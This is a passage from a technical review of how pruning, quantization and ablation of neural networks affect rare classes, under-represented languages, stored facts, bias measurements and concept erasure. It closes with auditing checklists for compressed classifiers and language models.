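The study emphasises the first column, where the error rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for everyone else, and connects this to the scarcity of blond men. But the errors in that column are on men who are not blond, and such men are not scarce. Blond men appear in the second column, where their error rate rose by 5.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for other blond people. However, the unpruned networks already recognised a smaller share of blond men, and pruning reduced the number recognised by about 14%, compared with 10% for other blond people. Total errors rose by about 24.5% for each sex, so whether men fared worse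 depends on the measure. The evidence on age is more consistent. Total errors rose by 35.84% for people not labelled young, who are the minority, and by 20.64% for the young.

According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), research since then shows that pruned networks match the originals overall but tend to do worse on under-represented or complex classes. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that this can be avoided at fairly high sparsity. They also used CelebA, but they trained for longer and deleted the smallest weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer, as the earlier work had done. Most of their networks learned 40 attributes at once, such as wavy hair and glasses. These networks were slightly more accurate than the unpruned ones even at 99% sparsity.

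Iofinova and colleagues measured bias amplification, or how much predictions exaggerate a link in the data. For example, if 80% of the people with wavy hair are women, but 85% of those the network labels wavy-haired are women, the amplification is 0.05. Bias amplification rose very little up to 90–95% sparsity, but clearly beyond that. Networks trained on a single attribute were about as biased before pruning as the 40-attribute networks were at 99.5% sparsity, and pruning changed their bias little.

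Pruning also made the attributes harder to separate. Iofinova and colleagues predicted the network's output for each attribute from its outputs for the other 39. On average, the other outputs explained 31% of the variation in the unpruned networks and 36% at 99.5% sparsity. The researchers attribute this to greater entanglement in a more compact representation.

### Rare diseases

Chest X-rays offer a more direct test, because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, used two collections, of 112,120 and 257,018 X-rays. Classes had from under 100 to over 70,000 training images. For each collection they trained 30 networks, then pruned them by magnitude in steps of 5% up to 95%, without retraining. They scored each disease by average precision, which is 1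 when the network ranks every X-ray showing the disease above every X-ray without it.

The mean score first fell significantly at 65% sparsity in the smaller collection and 60% in the larger. Rarer diseases generally lost a fifth of their score at lower sparsity than common ones. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and that sparsity level was 0.61 in the smaller collection and 0.93 in the larger. Rarer diseases also lost more at 95% sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

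At the highest sparsities, however, average precision exaggerates the difference between common and rare labels. A network that ranks images at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images that show the condition. In one version of the smaller collection, "no finding" applies to about 38% of the test images, and the rarest label to 0.26%. If both labels started with a score of 0.6 and pruning reduced the network to random guessing, the score would fall by 37% for the common label and by more than 99% for the rare one, although the network could no longer detect either. The results at moderate sparsity are therefore better evidence that pruning harms the detection of rare diseases first.

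Holste and colleagues also found that pruning reduces performance in similar ways on diseases that often occur together. Emphysema is much more common than pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the centre of the chest), but the two often occur in the same patients. Based on frequency alone, their curves should have differed by 0.58, on a scale where 0 means identical, but they differed by only 0.18. This could be because the two diseases share weights in the network, or because their scores depend partly on the same X-rays.

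In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested whether the pattern occurs only with magnitude pruning. They used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, two network designs, four pruning methods and 20 levels of sparsity, with three training runs for each combination, making 960 configurations. The pruning methods were magnitude pruning, random deletion, and SNIP and GraSP, which both choose weights using the slope of the loss.

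Rarer classes generally lost accuracy earlier, and lost more, under all four methods. SNIP caused the smallest losses, magnitude pruning did little harm until accuracy collapsed at high sparsity, and random deletion caused severe losses almost immediately. Part of the difference between methods may come from timing, because the networks pruned with SNIP and GraSP trained on the medical images after pruning, while the other two methods deleted weights from trained networks without retraining. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of timing.

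Pruning also damaged the heat maps that mark the parts of an image responsible for a diagnosis. The damage depended on the pruning method and had no consistent relation to how common the disease was. Magnitude pruning at 95% sparsity left at least 99% of the measured slopes connecting the examined layer's activations to the diagnosis close to zero. The layer still responded to images, so checking its activations alone would have missed the failure.

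Khalid and colleagues suggest that common diseases have several redundant pathways through the network, while rare ones depend on a few that pruning can easily cut. They didn't test this. Borobia and colleagues offered nearly the opposite explanation for why common features were damaged more in their small language models.

### Lost knowledge or bad labels?

The damage may be less serious than it appears from the counts if many exemplars are mislabelled or ambiguous. To check, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet photographs, a balanced mix of exemplars and other images, without telling them which were which.

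| What people reported | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or too little in the image to tell | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Must distinguish very similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Cartoon, painting or other abstract depiction | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one label to the other loses nothing, and a network that stops agreeing with a wrong label has improved. Images with several valid labels or a wrong label make up a substantial part of the exemplars. But the widest relative gap is for images that require a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab, where a changed answer may well be a real loss. The categories overlap, so the figures can't be used to separate the harmless changes from the real losses.

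The unpruned networks already misclassified many of the exemplars. They were right on only 26.21% of the exemplars found at 30% sparsity. They were right on 39.81% of those found at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.20% of the remaining images. Heavier pruning thus affected more images that the networks had previously classified correctly.

*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) showed that pruning can selectively reduce how well a network fits wrong labels. The experiments gave random wrong labels to 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images in CIFAR-10. Without pruning, the network learned the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the mislabelled images. At the best sparsity level, this gap in loss was 1.38 to 2.97, and performance on new images improved by 5.2%, 16.1%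 and 34.6% at the three noise levels. In the original data, the images most harmed by pruning were mainly unusual examples, and some had wrong or ambiguous labels.

Jin and colleagues found harm to particular groups of images only at fairly high sparsity. They attribute this harm to having fewer weights, because narrower networks they trained without pruning had similar difficulties. If they are right, starting with a small network wouldn't avoid the problem.

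Wrong labels may also explain part of the harm pruning does to the classification of rare diseases. Holste and colleagues selected the 5% of X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most, and the five rarest diseases appeared among them 3 to 15 times as often as among the rest. But the labels for five rare diseases came from the text of radiology reports, so rare diseases may be mislabelled more often. Six radiologists reviewed 240 X-rays and fully agreed with the labels for 55% of the selected ones and 57.5% of the others. They rated the selected X-rays as slightly poorer in quality and harder to diagnose. None of these differences was statistically significant.

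### Auditing a pruned classifier

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to prune a classifier and find out what it costs.

1. Train several networks at each sparsity level, along with two separate sets of unpruned ones. Comparing the unpruned sets with each other measures how much networks differ by chance. Hooker and colleagues and Holste and colleagues used 30 networks per setting, while Iofinova and colleagues used five and Khalid and colleagues three. Small sets may be enough to detect a collapse, but not a modest change in a class with 50 test images.

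2. Compare the results for each class and each group that matters. Report errors in percentage points as well as relative changes, and choose the measure in advance, since the CelebA results for men look better or worse depending on that choice.

3. Compare the results for each image. The most common prediction is a blunt measure. If 16 of 30 unpruned networks answer "blond" and 14 of 30 pruned ones do, the majority has flipped, although only two votes have moved. If the count goes from 30 to 16, the majority stays the same. Hooker and colleagues in their 2020 study therefore also added up the changes in votes for every label, which gives 4 in the first case and 28 in the second. Ranking images by this total lets a reviewer start with the largest changes, and it requires no information about the sex, age or ethnicity of the people in them.

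4. Look at the images that changed, and separate bad labels from unusual but valid examples. Low confidence doesn't distinguish them. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, built training sets that were 20% unusual images and 20% mislabelled ones, and by the end of ordinary training the networks gave both kinds similarly low probabilities. The two separated when the researchers supplied extra flipped and cropped copies of the images with the lowest confidence. The networks learned the unusual images faster, while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom.

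5. Set the lowest acceptable accuracy for the worst-affected class, then choose the highest sparsity that meets it. In the chest X-ray study, the average score held until 60–65% sparsity, but a limit meant to protect the rarest diseases would probably have to be lower. Iofinova and colleagues' face classifiers could lose 90% of their weights with little added bias.

If no useful level of sparsity passes, the damage can still be reduced. Iofinova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each attribute so that the network predicted it about as often as it occurred, which almost eliminated bias amplification at up to 90% sparsity. They also used human labels instead of the network's predictions for the 5% of images on which the unpruned network was least certain, which reduced the average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%. Another option is to change the average used to choose what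 to compress. Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, estimated how important each part of a medical image classifier was to different groups of patients, and used these estimates to set the number of bits for each part. With 4 to 6 bits per weight on average, their networks recovered much of the accuracy of uniform 8-bit networks and did better on the worst-served group.

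## Compressing a language model and checking what it lost

A language model has no fixed list of classes to check one by one after pruning. Engineers usually judge a compressed model by multiple-choice tests and by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the average loss is the same as if the model always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one. Both measures can stay good while the model loses much of its ability to use Swahili or write code. In the chest X-ray studies, performance fell first on the rarest diseases, but language models lose facts in a different pattern.

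### Choosing weights without retraining

Retraining a large language model after every round of deletions costs too much, so engineers usually prune it in a single pass and stop there. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, compare magnitude pruning with two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, that also take a weight's inputs into account. Wanda multiplies each squared weight by the average square of the input x that it acts on:

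score = w² × average of x²

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is typically 20, and a weight of 1 on an input that is typically 0.5. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1 because it is smaller. Wanda deletes the weight of 1, because multiplying the squared weight by the squared input gives it a score of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, compared with 0.01 × 400 = 4 for the weight of 0.1. Apart from a constant factor, this is the Optimal Brain Damage score, with the error measured in the neuron's weighted sum of inputs instead of in the network's loss.

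SparseGPT also accounts for inputs that vary together and adjusts the remaining weights. If two inputs to a neuron are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, deleting the 0.4 and raising the 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the neuron's total unchanged.

Wanda and SparseGPT get their information about inputs from calibration text, a small sample that engineers run through the model before pruning. A common choice is 128 passages from C4, a collection of English web pages. If a neuron responds only to Swahili, its activation stays near zero throughout an English sample, so Wanda gives every weight that multiplies its activation a score near zero, however large the weight. Weights that matter only for text missing from the sample are therefore among the first removed.

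Quantization keeps the weights but rounds them. With 4 bits, each weight becomes one of the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7, multiplied by a step size that a group of weights shares. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0, so coarse rounding also removes small weights, as pruning does. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text to reduce the resulting error.

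### Scores that guessing props up

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared these methods on dozens of tests. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, kept 84% of its average score on knowledge tests after Wanda deleted half its weights, but only 40% on reasoning tests. They conclude that compression largely spares factual knowledge. Their percentages of correct answers on four of the tests are:

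| | Original | Wanda, 50% pruned | SparseGPT, 50% pruned | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.4 | 40.6 | 48.3 | 61.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 33.3 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 31.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 30.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 22.0 |

Some of the apparent resilience comes from the multiple-choice format. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond offer four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The pruned models do no better than that on GPQA-Diamond, yet their scores are still at least two thirds of the original. On MMLU, the model pruned with Wanda kept 66% of its score but only 43% of its lead over guessing, which fell from 36.4 points to 15.6. GSM8K requires a written answer, so guessing earns almost nothing. The model kept 25% of its score there, so reasoning did suffer more than knowledge, but by a smaller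 margin than the averages suggest.

Quantization did much less harm than deleting weights. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 saves three quarters of the space, while deleting half the weights saves at most half. Even so, AWQ barely changed the MMLU score, and its worst result in the table is a loss of about a quarter on MATH-500.

### The same question in two formats

MMLU and GSM8K differ in their questions as well as their formats. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions in both formats. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 questions with accompanying passages in each of nine languages, taken from the TyDiQA dataset. Deleting half the weights with Wanda lowered the accuracy of open answers by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

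Their paired test first gives the original model each question in two formats. In the open format, the model writes its own answer by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, and the answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of four possible answers and take the most probable one as its choice. They keep only the questions that the original model gets right in both formats. They then test the pruned model on those questions in both formats and record whether it gets each one right in both, only in multiple choice, only in the open format, or in neither.

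For 28% of the questions kept, the model ended up answering correctly only when it chose from the list. This share was 12% for English, 34% for Russian, 35% for Arabic, 39% for Swahili and 50% for Bengali. The model got few questions wrong in both formats.

The pruned model also ranked many of the lost answers highly. For questions it could answer only from the list, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For questions the original model got wrong, the median was 17. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so the model loses an answer even if its first token falls only to third place. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers the rank of answers without erasing them.

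One example is a question about when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The first token of the reference answer had dropped to third place among the pruned model's predictions, but the model still chose that answer from a list. Since 1427 is in the 15th century, the new answer is vaguer but not false. Scoring that looks for particular words probably counts some changes of wording as lost answers.

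Two further experiments support demotion. When each model made ten random attempts at a question and needed only one to be right, the original model succeeded on 57.0% of questions and the pruned one on 56.3%. With a single greedy attempt, the scores were 46.9% and 37.8%. Showing one worked example before the question also closed most of the gap between the models. With shortened passages, the gap shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

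A correct answer among ten attempts doesn't help a user who can't tell which attempt is right. Allowing ten attempts recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures but also 19.5% of the original model's, so only part of the recovery is specific to pruning.

Choosing from the list is even weaker evidence. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so the right one may often have been the only option that appeared in the passage. Replacing them with similarly spelled answers hardly changed the result, but wouldn't have removed that clue. Because the model always had the passage, the experiment measures whether it can read and produce an answer, and provides little evidence about whether it can recall a fact from memory.

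### Where demotion doesn't fit

Bengali had the largest share of answers that were right only from the list, but ten attempts recovered just 12% of the pruned model's failures in both Bengali and Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili. A worked example reduced the Bengali loss only from 10.0 points to 7.5. Wen and colleagues suspect that more of the loss is genuine in languages that are hard to split into tokens. The rank of the first token may also be misleading in these languages, because that token can be a small fragment that begins many words.

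Small Qwen3 models are another exception. Among those from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion ones clearly lost more in open answers than in multiple choice. The smaller ones also lost the ability to pick the right answer from a list. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B, yet after pruning it got 49.6% of its kept questions right only when it could choose from a list. For Mistral-7B, the figure was 38.7%. Larger Qwen models may store the same information in several places, so that pruning weakens the signal without eliminating it, but nobody has located the weights responsible.

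*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* gives some independent support for this general pattern, reporting that pruned models can do well on tasks that don't involve generating text but often fail on those that do.

### Facts about famous and obscure subjects

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested recall by asking models questions without an accompanying passage. They compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 pruning and quantization methods, and excluded one method from the comparison because it wrecked two of the models. The other ten, applied at various strengths, produced 105 compressed models. The researchers used two sets of questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions and measures how well known each subject is by its Wikipedia page views. They divided it into equal thirds of common, middling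 and rare facts. The second set, Head-to-Tail, covers films, books, academic publications and general knowledge.

The study measured retention (accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before) and the loss rate (the share of previously right answers that became wrong).

| Number of compressed models (of 105) | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Retention higher for rare facts than for common ones | 104 | 82 |
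| Retention of common facts below the overall figure | 92 | 49 |
| Loss rate higher for common facts than for rare ones | 93 | 48 |

The difference was small for most 4-bit quantization, where each group's retention was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. Pruning produced a large difference, and with half the individual weights removed, retention of rare facts on PopQA was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure. At the heaviest compression settings, the difference often shrank because the models got almost everything wrong.

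The models still knew common facts best after compression. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 26% of PopQA correctly and scored about 30 points higher on common facts than on the others, which implies roughly 46% for common facts and 16% for rare ones. If each group lost 30% of its accuracy, common facts would lose about 14 points and rare ones about 5. Common facts therefore tend to lose more points simply because they start higher. This doesn't resolve the conflict with the chest X-ray results, because rare diseases there lost a larger share of their original scores, while rare facts here usually lose a smaller share.

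Low starting scores explain part of it, because retention also counts questions that the compressed model newly gets right. Suppose the original model answers 400 of 1,000 common questions and 100 of 1,000 rare ones correctly. Compression turns 30% of the right answers wrong in each group and happens to turn 20 wrong answers right in each. The common group falls from 400 to 300 and keeps 75%. The rare group falls from 100 to 90 and keeps 90%, even though both groups lost the same share of their original right answers. A similar effect may account for much of the result on Head-to-Tail, where the loss rate was higher for common facts in fewer than half of the models.

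Lucky answers can't explain the PopQA results, because the loss rate there was also higher for common facts in 93 of 105 models. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it lost 19.1% of its right answers about rare facts and about twice that share of its other right answers. But the model may have guessed some of the rare facts rather than recalled them. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can often lower its training loss on a rare fact by predicting a likely generic answer. Asked for the occupation of an obscure person, a model might answer "politician" because so many people with Wikipedia pages are politicians. That guess would sometimes be right, and compression could easily leave the common pattern behind it in place. Wu and colleagues didn't separate guesses from recall, which a test could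 do by asking about the same subject in several ways and keeping only the facts that the model gets right each time.

Even mild compression changed many answers. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ made 22.3% of its previously correct PopQA answers wrong, while its perplexity rose only from 7.1 to 8.4. The median confidence in these newly wrong answers, after the researchers adjusted the scores to track accuracy, was 0.50 for rare facts and 0.60 for common ones, so a user would get little warning. The study did not measure how many answers would change after a harmless alteration, so part of the 22.3% may be answers that the model was always about as likely to get wrong as right.

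### Rare features inside the model

When Borobia and colleagues pruned small language models, the rarest sparse-autoencoder features survived best, but these survival rates are harder to interpret once you consider the pruned models' perplexity.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Rarest fifth surviving | Most common fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
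| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

The last model is useless, since its next-token predictions are on average as uncertain as a uniform choice among 34,000 tokens. Yet by this measure it has kept about two thirds of its rarest features. A surviving direction is therefore poor evidence that the model can still use what the direction represents. The result also fits the suspicion that rare latents match because both autoencoders started from the same random numbers.

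*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) avoided that problem by using one autoencoder, trained on the original model, for every version. Duan quantized two small models to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the same text through each version, and counted a latent as surviving if its activations before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9. At 6 bits, 62.4% of latents survived in Pythia-70M and 51.3% in Gemma 2 2B.

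The best single predictor of whether a latent survived was its peak activation. In Gemma, 5% of latents in the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% in the strongest quarter. This seems to support the toy models' result that weak signals are vulnerable. When Duan's analysis controlled for peak activation, rarer latents were no more fragile than common ones and, if anything, survived better.

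However, Duan excluded latents active on fewer than one token in a thousand. A feature for a little-known person would be active on far fewer tokens than that, so the analysis leaves out the features most like the facts in question. Borobia and colleagues' rarest fifth may include some of these features, but an autoencoder has few examples from which to learn a feature that rare.

### What "rare" refers to

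Researchers have no agreed definition of rare knowledge. Badhe and colleagues distinguish four kinds, covering languages and dialects, cultures, specialised subjects, and periods too recent or too remote to appear much in the training text. Some of the disagreement over compression comes from treating these kinds as the same thing.

A model uses Swahili vocabulary and grammar in every Swahili sentence, so pruning that damages them damages everything the model does in Swahili, including answering questions about a passage. PopQA's questions about obscure and famous people are all in English and use the same grammar, so only the facts differ in rarity. A model can therefore lose its Swahili and keep a good share of the obscure facts it knows in English. A rare disease in an X-ray classifier is a third case, because the classifier has to recognise it from images and has a separate output for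 each class.

The Swahili loss also has another possible cause, because the calibration text was in English.

### The text that decides what stays

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, measured how much the calibration text matters. They pruned 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, always using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and varied only where the text came from. Each figure is the percentage of the original model's score that remained, averaged over the tests in that category:

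| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mostly code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mix of all four | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Code retention ranges from almost nothing to 60% depending on the calibration data, while common sense performance appears unaffected by the choice. Rarity probably doesn't explain the loss, because code makes up a substantial part of current language models' training data. C4 contains little code, and that seems to have been enough for pruning to destroy the ability.

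The equal mix kept more overall than any of the 15 single sources. Its lead over C4 was 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and 18.8 at 60%, so the choice of calibration text matters most when pruning is heavy. The choice mattered much less with Wanda, probably because SparseGPT, unlike Wanda, also refits the remaining weights to that text. If no suitable text is available, the original model can generate it. Xu and colleagues had the model generate samples for each of the four categories and kept the less repetitive ones. Calibrating on these samples did 1.7 points worse than the equal mix on Llama and 1.8 points better on Qwen2.5-7B.

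Better calibration solves only part of the problem. When Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a calibration sample balanced across languages, the pruned model improved in both formats, but the gap between open answers and multiple choice stayed at about 44 points. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, found that calibrating on the language a model will be used for preserves its perplexity in that language but doesn't consistently improve its performance on tasks. They attribute this to the loss of subtler features that aren't specific to any language and that support knowledge and reasoning.

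Calibration also can't explain why rare facts held up well on PopQA, because Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text. Calibration probably contributed a lot to the damage to languages and code, while the results on facts depend more on what the model knew beforehand and how the researchers scored it.

### Bias that averages conceal

Compression can change a model's stereotypes while barely changing its overall bias score. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, a set of sentences that link occupations to male or female pronouns, and recorded how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical version. When they quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits with OmniQuant, that share rose by about 6 points for male pronouns and fell by about 4 for female ones, while the overall score hardly changed.

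Scores for single occupations changed far more than the overall score. After SparseGPT deleted two of every four consecutive weights, Llama's preference for the stereotype of a female secretary fell from 71.9% to 18.8%, while the overall score fell by 2.2 points. The new figure is further from an even 50% than the old one, so the fall isn't an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 14.1 to 77.7 points, and this was the largest of many reported changes, so chance probably inflated it. Relying on either percentage would require more test sentences about secretaries.

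On BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, the overall change was between −5 and +4 points. von Rad and colleagues instead measured accuracy on BBQ, which fell from 79.2% to 50.5% when they deleted half of Llama's weights with Wanda, but only to 76.1% with 4-bit AWQ quantization. Lower accuracy could mean more stereotyping or worse reading comprehension, so it is best to count the types of wrong answer separately.

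### Checking a compressed model

Someone shrinking a language model can catch most of this damage before release, but this takes more testing than measuring perplexity.

1. Try 4-bit quantization before pruning, since it saves more space and usually does less harm. If pruning is necessary, include every language and type of task that the model will handle in the calibration text, and keep the test questions out of it.

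2. Put the same open questions to the original and the compressed model, using the prompts that real users will send. Compress the model a second time with a different calibration sample too. The number of answers that differ between the two compressed versions shows how much of the change is due to chance.

3. For each language, subject and level of popularity, count the answers lost and the answers gained. A group that goes from 100 right answers to 90 may have lost 10, or lost 30 and gained 20. For rare facts, ask each question in several ways before counting the original model as knowing the answer.

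4. Find out whether the lost answers are recoverable. Add a worked example to the prompt, and let the model make several attempts. If the example restores most of them, the developer can put it in the standard prompt. If even ten attempts rarely produce the answer, as in Bengali, then lighter compression or better calibration text is the more promising remedy. Multiple-choice scores can help with this diagnosis, but only after subtracting what guessing would earn.

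5. Measure how confident the model is in its newly wrong answers. If a product shows or withholds answers according to confidence, the threshold has to be set again on the compressed model.

6. Report bias for each group separately, along with the number of test items, and retest any large change on new items.

7. Retest any monitoring tool that reads the model's activations. Duan found that rounding Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the latents he tracked fell below his threshold for survival. A monitor that relied on one of them could stop working properly while every ordinary score went up.

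## Switching off a single neuron or direction

Ablation targets a specific feature, unlike compression, which destroys features unintentionally. A researcher finds the neuron or direction that carries the feature, overrides its value while the network runs, and measures what changes.

In 2018, Morcos and Barrett adapted a method neuroscientists use to study brains, observing the effects of damage, by deleting neurons from image classifiers. They found that neurons that responded mainly to cats mattered no more than others. When the researchers deleted larger and larger groups of neurons, networks that could classify new images withstood this much better than networks that had only memorised their training images. Accidental damage to a network that generalises is therefore less likely to be severe, but the network may also keep a feature after someone deletes several of the neurons that represent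 it.

### Finding the direction and choosing a replacement value

Researchers now mostly look for directions instead of neurons. One way is to train a probe, a linear classifier that detects a property from the activations, and use its weights as the direction. Another is to subtract the average activation on inputs that lack the property from the average on inputs that have it. A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels, but someone has to read the inputs that activate each latent and decide what it represents.

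None of these methods shows that the network uses the direction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a property's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only claims near the bottom. They also cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Ablation therefore tests whether the network uses the direction, as well as removing it.

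The result depends on what replaces the original value. The usual choices are zero, the average over a dataset, or the value from a different input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them all on one scale. Take a pair of inputs that differ only in the feature, with activations a when it is present and a′ when it is absent, and let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

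λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 sets the neuron to its value when the feature is present, −1 sets it to its value when the feature is absent, and 0 sets it halfway between. Suppose a neuron is at 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4, far beyond anything a false statement would cause, so any harm might come from the unusual value rather than the missing feature. Setting it to its average is a dose of 0 if half the statements are true, but −0.98 if only one in a hundred is true, because the average is then 3.02.

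Setting a sparse autoencoder latent to zero is much milder than zeroing a neuron, because the latent is normally zero when its feature is absent. Some researchers go further and clamp an active latent to a negative value.

### Linear erasure with a guarantee

Projecting out one direction may leave others that a second probe can use to detect the same property. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, therefore trains one probe after another and deletes each one's direction. To remove the part of speech of each word (18 categories) from one layer of the language model BERT, it deleted 360 dimensions and still didn't fully remove the information. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) needed to delete only 17.

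LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) relies on the fact that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation, so if the averages are equal, every class gets the same average score. For any convex loss (the usual kind), the expected loss then can't be lower than that of a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to do better.

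Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change:

r(h) = h − A⁺PA(h − μ)

Here h is the activation and μ is its average. The matrix A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that are correlated with the concept after this rescaling, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling.

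The rescaling matters when some neurons are noisier than others. Suppose a concept raises two uncorrelated neurons by 1 each on average, and their variances are 1 and 4. Both LEACE and ordinary projection subtract a multiple s of the direction (1, 1). If d₁ and d₂ are the neurons' deviations from their averages, projection uses s = 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, while LEACE gives more weight to the less noisy neuron, with s = 0.8d₁ + 0.2d₂. Both remove the difference between the class averages, but the average squared change is 2.5 for projection and 1.6 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are identical when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in all directions.

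Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies by erasing gender from BERT's last layer. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often it correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE gives men and women the same average activations over the whole dataset, but differences within a profession, such as between male and female nurses, can remain.

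### Erasing a concept tied to a wanted one

Such leftover differences are unavoidable when the concept being removed is correlated with the property to be kept. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted to share an image model's activations so that others could detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without learning which patients had a chest tube, the usual treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

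If a linear score averages 1 for X-rays with pneumothorax and 0 for those without, whether or not there is a tube, it averages 0.88 over the X-rays with a tube and 0.11 over the rest. LEACE makes these two averages equal, so the score must either lose its diagnostic value or shift depending on whether there is a tube. In the simplest case, every X-ray with a tube drops by 0.77 relative to those without. An X-ray with both pneumothorax and a tube then scores on average only 0.23 higher than one with neither, and the tube is still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that, when two properties are correlated, no edit can hide one of them from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the other.

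They then tried instead to erase only the tube differences within each diagnosis. The scores below are the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | Original | LEACE | Erased within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
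| Tube within a diagnosis, linear reader | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced linear readers' advantage over guessing by about 43% and made treated cases harder for them to spot than untreated ones. A small neural network could still find the diagnosis almost as well as before, but it could also still find the tube. Erasing within each diagnosis reduced linear readers' advantage much less and hid the tube about as well. This improvement depends on a strong correlation between the two features. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, it didn't pass the statistical test that the researchers had set in advance.

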